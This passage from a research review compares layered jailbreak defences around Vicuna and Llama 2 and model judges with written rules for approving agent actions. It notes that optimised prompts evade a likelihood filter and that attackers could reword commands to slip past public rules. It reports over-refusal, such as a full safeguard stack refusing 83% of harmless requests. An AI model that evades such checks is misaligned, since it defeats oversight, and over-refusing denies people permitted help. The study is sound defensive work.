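Only the guard model made much difference to the main attack. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five barely changed the result.

The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with the fixed suffix but none of the fluent prompts that the search produced, so its developer could truthfully report a detection rate of 100% or 0%, depending on the attack tested.

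In ordinary tests, the middle probe scored a harmful benchmark prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time (an AUROC of 0.93) and blocked 89 of the 100 plain requests. But it blocked none of the 300 optimised prompts. Anthropic's fixed attacks on its own probe could not have revealed such a weakness. The early probe separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it had largely learned to recognise topics.

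The safeguards ranked differently against the second attack, in which another language model used Vicuna's reply to reword the request. This attack tried about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 in the main attack. With so few tries, it did worse against every safeguard except the guard model, where it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the main attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the main attack surrounded the request with text that the guard model flagged as a jailbreak, while the second attack reworded the request itself until it looked harmless.

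They add that 81% of these attempts still failed against the guard model, but 78% failed with no safeguard. Of 300 attempts, 58 succeeded with the guard model and 67 without it. The refusal-priming prompt, which was useless against the main attack, did best against the second one. It might do worse against an attacker who could try 720 prompts.

### Three meanings of failing together

The claim that two safeguards fail together can mean three things, which Alotaibi and Ahmed measure separately:

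- Same requests: when somebody attacks the safeguards one at a time, the attacks succeed on the same harmful requests.
- Same prompts: when both safeguards receive the same prompt, it tends to get past both or neither.
- Whole system: an attacker who faces all the safeguards at once still succeeds.

The formula for joint misses applies to validators tested on the same prompts. Suppose an attacker wants answers to ten forbidden questions. Validator A blocks long prompts, and validator B blocks prompts that contain certain words. Against A alone, the attacker gets answers to questions 1 to 5 with short prompts that contain those words. Against B alone, the attacker gets answers to the same five questions with long prompts that avoid them. If we count by question, both validators fail on the same five, so φ is 1. If we count by prompt, each validator blocks everything that got past the other,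 so φ is −1.

Neither number predicts how well A and B work together. The pair is no better than either validator alone if the attacker can ask all five questions briefly and without the forbidden words, but it blocks all five if none can be asked that way.

### Two attacks on an unprotected model

Separate attacks on Vicuna's safeguards often succeeded on the same requests. For the fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65. These safeguards may share blind spots, but differences in difficulty between requests could also produce joint failures on their own, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs.

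Alotaibi and Ahmed compared repeated runs of the main attack on Vicuna with no safeguard to find out how much agreement to expect. The correlation between any two runs averaged φ = 0.62. The attack's success rate was 74%, so both runs succeed on about 67 of 100 requests, neither on about 19, and only one on the other 14.

Five of the fifteen pairs of safeguards had a φ above 0.62. The highest, for the two probes, exceeded 0.62 by 0.026, which is within the range of 0.56 to 0.66 found between unprotected runs. The experiment therefore found no pair whose failures were more strongly correlated than the results of two separate attacks on an unprotected model.

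The safeguards still tend to fail on the same requests. If they failed independently, φ would be near 0, and two safeguards that each fail on 74% of requests would both fail on 55%, not 67%. The control only means that the results give no reason to think this overlap comes from the particular combination of safeguards. For some pairs that result was almost inevitable, because if neither safeguard stops the attack, attacking one and then the other amounts to attacking the unprotected model twice. The estimates are also imprecise, with a typical 95% interval for φ about 0.34 wide, so a moderate shared weakness could have gone unnoticed.

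The six pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.01 and 0.11. They are weak evidence of independence, because such unequal failure rates limit how high φ can be. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) corrects for this by dividing φ by the highest value that the two miss rates allow. For the guard model and the likelihood filter, that maximum is about 0.11, the same as the observed value, so nearly every request that got past the guard model must also have got past the filter.

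Alotaibi and Ahmed also estimated how much of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between requests. They measured a request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on it without safeguards. Comparing only requests of equal difficulty reduced the average φ of the fifteen pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. In a statistical model where the safeguards had only difficulty in common, the predicted φ was 0.487, 83% of the observed value.

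Difficulty may explain some of what remains too, because three unprotected runs per request measure it only coarsely, as a success rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The percentage also depends on the setting. It was 48% with the second attack, and Yang's similar estimate for language models that judge an agent's actions ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method. Knowing that difficulty explains the joint failures doesn't help the operator, because the easy requests still get past both safeguards.

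### Every safeguard on the same prompts

To measure failures on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts, 100 from the search against each safeguard and 100 from the search against unprotected Vicuna. They then tested every safeguard, and Vicuna alone, on all 800.

The likelihood filter and the early probe had a φ of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both let through whatever Vicuna answered. This φ is therefore not evidence that the two mechanisms are similar or share blind spots. Of the other safeguards, the token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786.

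The test of Vicuna alone showed this. For each safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated how closely its failures matched the harmful answers Vicuna gave without protection. In the eighteen pairs where at most one safeguard changed how the answer was produced, the pair's φ was within 0.04 of the smaller of the two safeguards' values. These figures come from only one of the three runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every test of this kind.

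### Predicted and measured results for whole stacks

A designer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict that the full stack will fail only on requests for which the attack on each safeguard succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of attacking the full stack.

| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
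| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The prediction was too optimistic for every stack except the full one, where attacks succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six safeguards together improved on the best of them by 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17.

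Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but for the pairs, chance in the search may be enough to explain it. The prediction counts a request as safe if either of two searches failed on it, even if that search failed by chance. Applied to two runs against unprotected Vicuna, the same method would predict a success rate of 67% when the true rate is 74%, a 7-point error that is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs. With six searches, at least one is more likely to fail by chance, so the prediction should be further off. Either explanation gives designers reason to distrust such predictions.

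### Harmless requests

False refusals were also more common than predicted. Chance in the search cannot explain this, because the harmless prompts did not come from a search. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and counted a false refusal whether a safeguard blocked the request or Vicuna declined it. Vicuna alone refused 8%. With a single safeguard, the rate ranged from 8% for either of the two filters to 39% for the priming prompt, with the guard model at 26%.

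In separate tests, 60 of the 100 requests were refused under at least one safeguard. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused Vicuna to refuse. The priming prompt and the aggregator change the text that Vicuna processes, so the probes in the stack read different activations than in the separate tests. The usual calculation for combining false alarms therefore does not apply.

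The full stack refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests meant to reveal unnecessary refusals. These requests sound more dangerous than ordinary traffic, so this refusal rate is not comparable with the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on live conversations.

Against the main attack, the six additional safeguards stopped too few extra attempts to justify the harmless requests they blocked. The guard model alone let 9 of 300 attempts succeed and refused 26% of the harmless requests. All seven safeguards together let 7 succeed and refused 83%. The other six might have helped more against the second attack, which the guard model did little to stop.

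### A model that refuses more readily

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, on which the main attack succeeded only 15% of the time without safeguards. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request in both collections. Llama 2 alone refused half of the 100 harmless counterparts. Without the guard model, attacks on the stack succeeded 6.3% of the time. The predicted rate was 1.3%, and the rate for its best single safeguard was 5.3%.

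Agreement between unprotected runs varied too much, from φ = 0.17 to 0.50, to be a useful baseline for the safeguards. After two unprotected runs, no pair of safeguards had shown more agreement than those runs did. The third run lowered the unprotected level so much that this conclusion no longer held. Repeating an attack only once is therefore not a reliable control.

Safeguards that blocked many prompts did not always protect the model. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded.

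Attacks succeeded 50% of the time with the aggregator and 15% without any safeguard, mostly because the search against the aggregator had found stronger prompts. On those prompts, attacks succeeded 53% of the time with the aggregator and 42% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The aggregator could still do harm if small changes to a prompt make a model less likely to refuse, because most of the answers it compares would then be harmful.

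### Limits of the experiment

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat are small models from 2023, and the experiment covered only single-message jailbreaks, so its results are weak evidence of how the same safeguards would perform around a 2026 model. The method also works only for safeguards that fail fairly often. Operators most need to know the correlation between safeguards that stop nearly every attack, but those safeguards produce too few failures for the method to measure it.

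The grading was unreliable. When the automatic grader judged the same answer twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed 4.7% of the time. It gave no verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader counted 167 of those as successful attacks. One of the two authors labelled 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The author agreed with the grader on 79% of a sample of clear cases but only 56% of the cases where the grader's verdicts had differed. Using the author's labels raised attack success by up to 6 percentage points, but no pair of safeguards had a higher attack success rate than the unprotected model. Errors of this size cannot explain the drop from 74% to 3% with the guard model, but they could affect the small differences between the other safeguards.

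The paper is a preprint, and its figures have changed. Yang quotes correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 for fifteen pairs from the first version, but in the November 2026 revision the range is 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that in an earlier version, searches against different safeguards shared random numbers. This could make two safeguards appear to fail together when the searches had only repeated each other.

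Evidence on newer models is more favourable to combinations. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, examined 19 attacks and 15 defences and found that no single defence was best everywhere, but that some combinations stopped many attacks with little loss of quality in ordinary answers. They report that the defences also worked on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They had first discarded defences and combinations that made ordinary answers much worse, which may be one reason why the loss of quality was so much smaller than in the seven-safeguard stack. Their attackers were also weaker. Four of the five attacks they used to compare defences relied on ready-made templates or on prompts optimised against other models, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack searched for prompts that would get past the particular safeguards in place.

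## Model judges and written rules that approve an agent's actions

An agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools, can cause harm directly, for example by deleting a database or uploading a password to a public website, whereas a jailbroken chat model only produces text that someone still has to use. Many operators therefore check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang describes a common arrangement in which written rules detect dangerous patterns in the action's text, one or more language models judge whether to allow it, and sometimes a person reviews it. Researchers call these models judges. Unlike a guard model, a judge is usually a general chat model given instructions rather than special training.

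An operator who distrusts a single judge can add others from different companies. Most evidence on how much this helps comes from studies of judges that assess answers rather than actions.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information a group of correlated measurements contains. Suppose that n judges are equally reliable and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average vote is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single vote. For independent judges it would be 1/n, so the panel's average is only as precise as that of

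n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This is the effective number of judges, or of votes. It equals n when errors are independent and 1 when all judges err on the same cases. Adding judges never raises it above 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

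All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, while judges with independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors were correlated.

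People often disagree about the sentence pairs used. If the judges share a reading that 40 of the 100 people also chose, that reading counts as a shared error, which may exaggerate the correlation. But on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the panel was worth only 2.0 votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used that second kind of task to test five small open models with two prompts each. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used 21 judges at Amazon, made up of seven models from different families with three prompts each. They asked each judge whether the text about a product supports a claim, such as that a laptop stand is silver.

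| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Scarinci and colleagues: seven model families, three prompts each | 21 | 0.36 | about 2.6 |

In the Amazon study, using different models improved accuracy more than using different prompts. Three judges from different model families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for three prompts given to the same model.

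The effective number of votes measures how much the judges repeat each other, so a panel worth 2.6 votes can still be accurate. The 21 judges' majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. That figure is somewhat too high, because experts reviewed only the 11% of labels that the majority had disputed, and the rest were counted as correct. In a sample of 400 undisputed labels, an expert overturned 12.

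Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They left out other questions so that two good models would not seem alike merely because both were usually right.

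On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

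Buying models from different companies removes only a small part of this overlap. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often. More accurate models agreed on errors more often even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

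These comparisons show which models make similar errors but not why. The figures for random choice assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but exam questions often include a wrong option that is nearly right. Two models can both choose it, as two students might, without having learned from the same text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for such differences between answers and between questions.

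Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that also uses how confident the models are. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that two models give to the same option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. They then calculate c_exp, the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy, and define similarity as

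κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, with complete confidence. Independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%, of questions. If these two agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased this similarity only slightly, which suggests that question difficulty is not the main reason for the trend.

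The same pattern appears in models from 2026. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each judged 91% to 93% of answer pairs correctly, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges worth only 1.41 independent votes. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models was only 0.07. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open models was worth 3.83 independent votes, but its majority was right less often than that of the three frontier models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%), because many of the weaker judges' votes were wrong.

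### Shared training or shared difficulty

Models may make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, or because some cases are hard for any judge, as Eckhardt and Lee argued about programs. A model with a different training history should help if the shared text is the cause, but an operator needs another kind of check if the cases are hard for every language model.

None of these studies varied the training data while holding everything else constant. Hossain and colleagues came closest by training three open models further on human preferences, a step that most commercial models go through. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this kind of training alone probably does not explain why frontier models make similar errors. The experiment did not test the effect of the much larger body of text that models are first trained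 on.

Several researchers tried instead to subtract the effect of difficulty, but the answer depends on whose difficulty they measured:

- Kohli used disagreement among people. It explained 6.8% of the panel's lost accuracy on the main dataset, or 13.5% with a finer scale.
- Hossain and colleagues used the errors of small open models. Adjusting for these left the correlation between frontier models on one benchmark almost unchanged, at 0.467 instead of 0.465.
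- Yang used the errors of two other judges of the same general type. These explained 54% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on what counted as a miss.

These results measure different things, so any comparison is rough. Still, difficulty seems to explain more when it is measured with models similar to the judges. The small open models were a poor measure of difficulty for frontier models, since a correlation of 0.07 means that one group's errors reveal little about what the other finds hard. But if similar models had all learned the same misconception, they would fail on the same cases, and the analysis would count those cases as difficult. Comparing errors alone therefore cannot separate difficulty from shared misconceptions.

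### Judges give similar models higher marks

Shared errors also affect how a judge assesses another model's work. Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions in both multiple-choice and open form. Nine judges marked the open answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

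Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this is legitimate, because good models resemble good judges, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version, compared with Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

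A judge model will accept a wrong answer from another model if it would give the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Weaker models scored too high because some of their errors matched the key, while stronger models scored too low because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

A judge based on the agent's own model might therefore approve some of the agent's mistakes. However, neither study tested actions, and Goel and colleagues did not establish that similarity causes the higher marks. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem.

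### Adding written rules to a judge

A written rule shares no training data with a model judge. Yang tested whether this makes their misses more independent, using 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as commands, web requests and database queries. Of these, 560 were labelled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". Four judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, read each action and returned a verdict of allow, warn, block or send to human review.

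The rule layer had 174 rules, each searching the text for a pattern, such as a command that deletes every file on a computer. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) had presented the system five months earlier. The system undoes nine kinds of disguise before applying the rules. For example, an agent might store the name of the delete command in a variable and run the variable, so that the name never appears next to the files to be deleted.

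Two of the Claude judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. Both missed 29 of the same actions, or 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses had been independent. This corresponds to a miss correlation φ of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but adding them to one of these judges worked better than adding the other judge. The rules and that judge both missed only 7 actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

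This result requires both validators to examine every action. In the design Yang described in May, the rules run first, and the optional judge checks only actions that the rules have marked with a warning or for review. A dangerous action that the rules allow outright never reaches the judge. To get the 1.3% result, an operator has to send every action to the judge, which is slower and costs more. As a precaution, the May system sends an action to human review if the judge is unreachable.

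Blocking an action whenever either validator rejects it also adds false alarms. The rules and a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and only six of those actions were flagged by both. Together they would have blocked 28, or 11%.

### Counting layers

The effective number of votes describes an average or a majority, but an action gets through this kind of gate only if every validator misses it. Yang therefore proposes a different measure, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent validators, all with the same typical miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

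n_mult = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the validators' individual miss rates. For the two Claude judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, which gives 1.32 layers. For the rules and one judge, g is 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, which gives 2.06 layers. Two independent validators would give exactly 2, and a higher value means the two fail together less often than chance would predict.

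The lowest possible value, or floor, is 1 only if both validators have the same miss rate. Suppose one misses 1% of actions, the other misses 20%, and the worse one misses everything the better one does. The worse validator adds nothing, but g is 0.045 and the formula gives 1.48 layers. With these miss rates, a value of 1.5 would look like half an extra layer even though the worse validator added almost nothing. Yang therefore reports the floor next to every result.

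| Combination | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

These figures count an action as caught only if a validator blocked it. If actions sent to human review also count as caught, the ranges are 1.21–1.57 for two judges and 1.80–2.13 for the rules and one judge. The last row is imprecise because only two actions got past all five validators.

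Four judges together counted as fewer layers than the rules combined with any one judge. Pairing judges from different companies did not help much either. The DeepSeek judge and GPT-5.5 together counted as 1.26 layers, which is within the range for pairs of Claude models. The DeepSeek judge and the rules together counted as 1.83 layers.

### What a new validator adds

Yang also counted directly how many more dangerous actions an additional validator catches. Across the four possible trios of judges, adding the fourth judge caught 22 more actions in total, while adding the rules caught 86. If human review counts as a catch, the totals are closer, at 21 for the fourth judge and 31 for the rules.

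A validator's own miss rate was a poor guide to how many more dangerous actions it would catch when added to the other validators. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting only outright blocks as catches, but caught nothing that any trio of judges had missed. The new rules mostly matched actions that all four judges already blocked. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but caught nine that had got past the trios. Operators who improve one validator may therefore gain more by studying the cases that get past the whole system than by lowering that validator's overall miss rate.

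### Actions the rules don't recognise

The rules' overall miss rate depends heavily on which actions are in the test. The developers tuned the rules on the first collection, of 300 actions. They also tested them on the second, of 630, and added rules for dangerous actions that got through. On these two collections, the rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions. The third collection covered cloud accounts, software supply chains and other areas that the rules had not been written for. On that collection, they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%.

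Such a rule layer still lets through about half of what the judge misses, even if its misses are independent of the judge's. The evidence for independence is also weaker on this collection. Rules and one judge were equivalent to 1.75 to 2.05 layers, but the floor was between 1.54 and 1.73 because the rules did so much worse than the judges. A later report on the same system, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), argues that rules have a structural limit that no further work on them can overcome.

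Even with all the actions combined, Yang did not establish that rules and judges fail independently. Finding no clear correlation is weak evidence of independence when the rules and a judge both missed only about ten actions. Yang decided in advance to call a rules-judge pair independent only if a miss by the rules at most doubled or halved the odds that the judge missed the same action. No pair met this standard after correction for multiple tests. For GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from a threefold decrease in the odds to a tenfold increase. All four pairs met a looser standard, but Yang rejected that standard because two judges whose misses were clearly correlated also met it.

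The actions were also fixed in advance, and no attacker was trying to get past the validators. Because the rules are public, an attacker could run them privately and reword a command until no rule matches, then try to get the judge to approve it. A rule based on where data came from, like those in CaMeL, would be harder to evade by rewording, but the experiment did not include one. It also did not test sequences of actions that look harmless one at a time, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending the result to a website. The May system has a separate component that looks for seven such sequences.

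### What counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review, while the other judges sent between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions if review counts as a catch, which makes it by far the best judge, but 9.8% if it doesn't, slightly less than the next-best judge's 10.9%. Changing the definition reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better when review counted as a catch. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges seemed to stop 21 more actions, but GPT-5.5 had sent eight of them to human review.

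The right choice depends on whether someone reads these requests carefully, and the experiment had no human reviewers. A judge that sent everything to a person for review would score perfectly under the generous definition, even though the person would be doing all the work.

The judges can also change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions, and 36 of these substitutions were visible only in the log of which model had responded. Conditions of use also mattered. The same recorded version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 6 of the 379 harmless actions in one collection and on 76 in another, where the instructions were delivered differently. The gap between judge pairs and rule pairs persisted through these changes, so it seems more dependable than any single miss rate.

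### The author's own rules

Yang alone wrote both the preprint that reports the experiment and the May report that introduced the rule system. The software is free under an open-source licence, but Yang also offers commercial licences on request, and so has an interest in finding that rules add more than another judge. All three collections of actions also come from the same project.

Yang's disclosures make a biased result less likely. Yang published the verdicts and analysis scripts, listed seven conclusions withdrawn along the way, and prominently reported the 52.9% miss rate and the useless cloud rules. But outsiders cannot repeat the whole experiment from the public files, because Yang shares some of the actions only on request.

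The best check is a test on RedCode-Exec, another team's collection of risky code. On the 558 pieces of code that three Claude judges and the rules all examined, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73% when only outright blocks counted. Rules and one judge again overlapped less than two judges did. Their results were 43% to 49% of the way from the floor to independence, compared with 11% to 19% for two judges, but on Yang's own actions rules and one judge had reached 86% or more.
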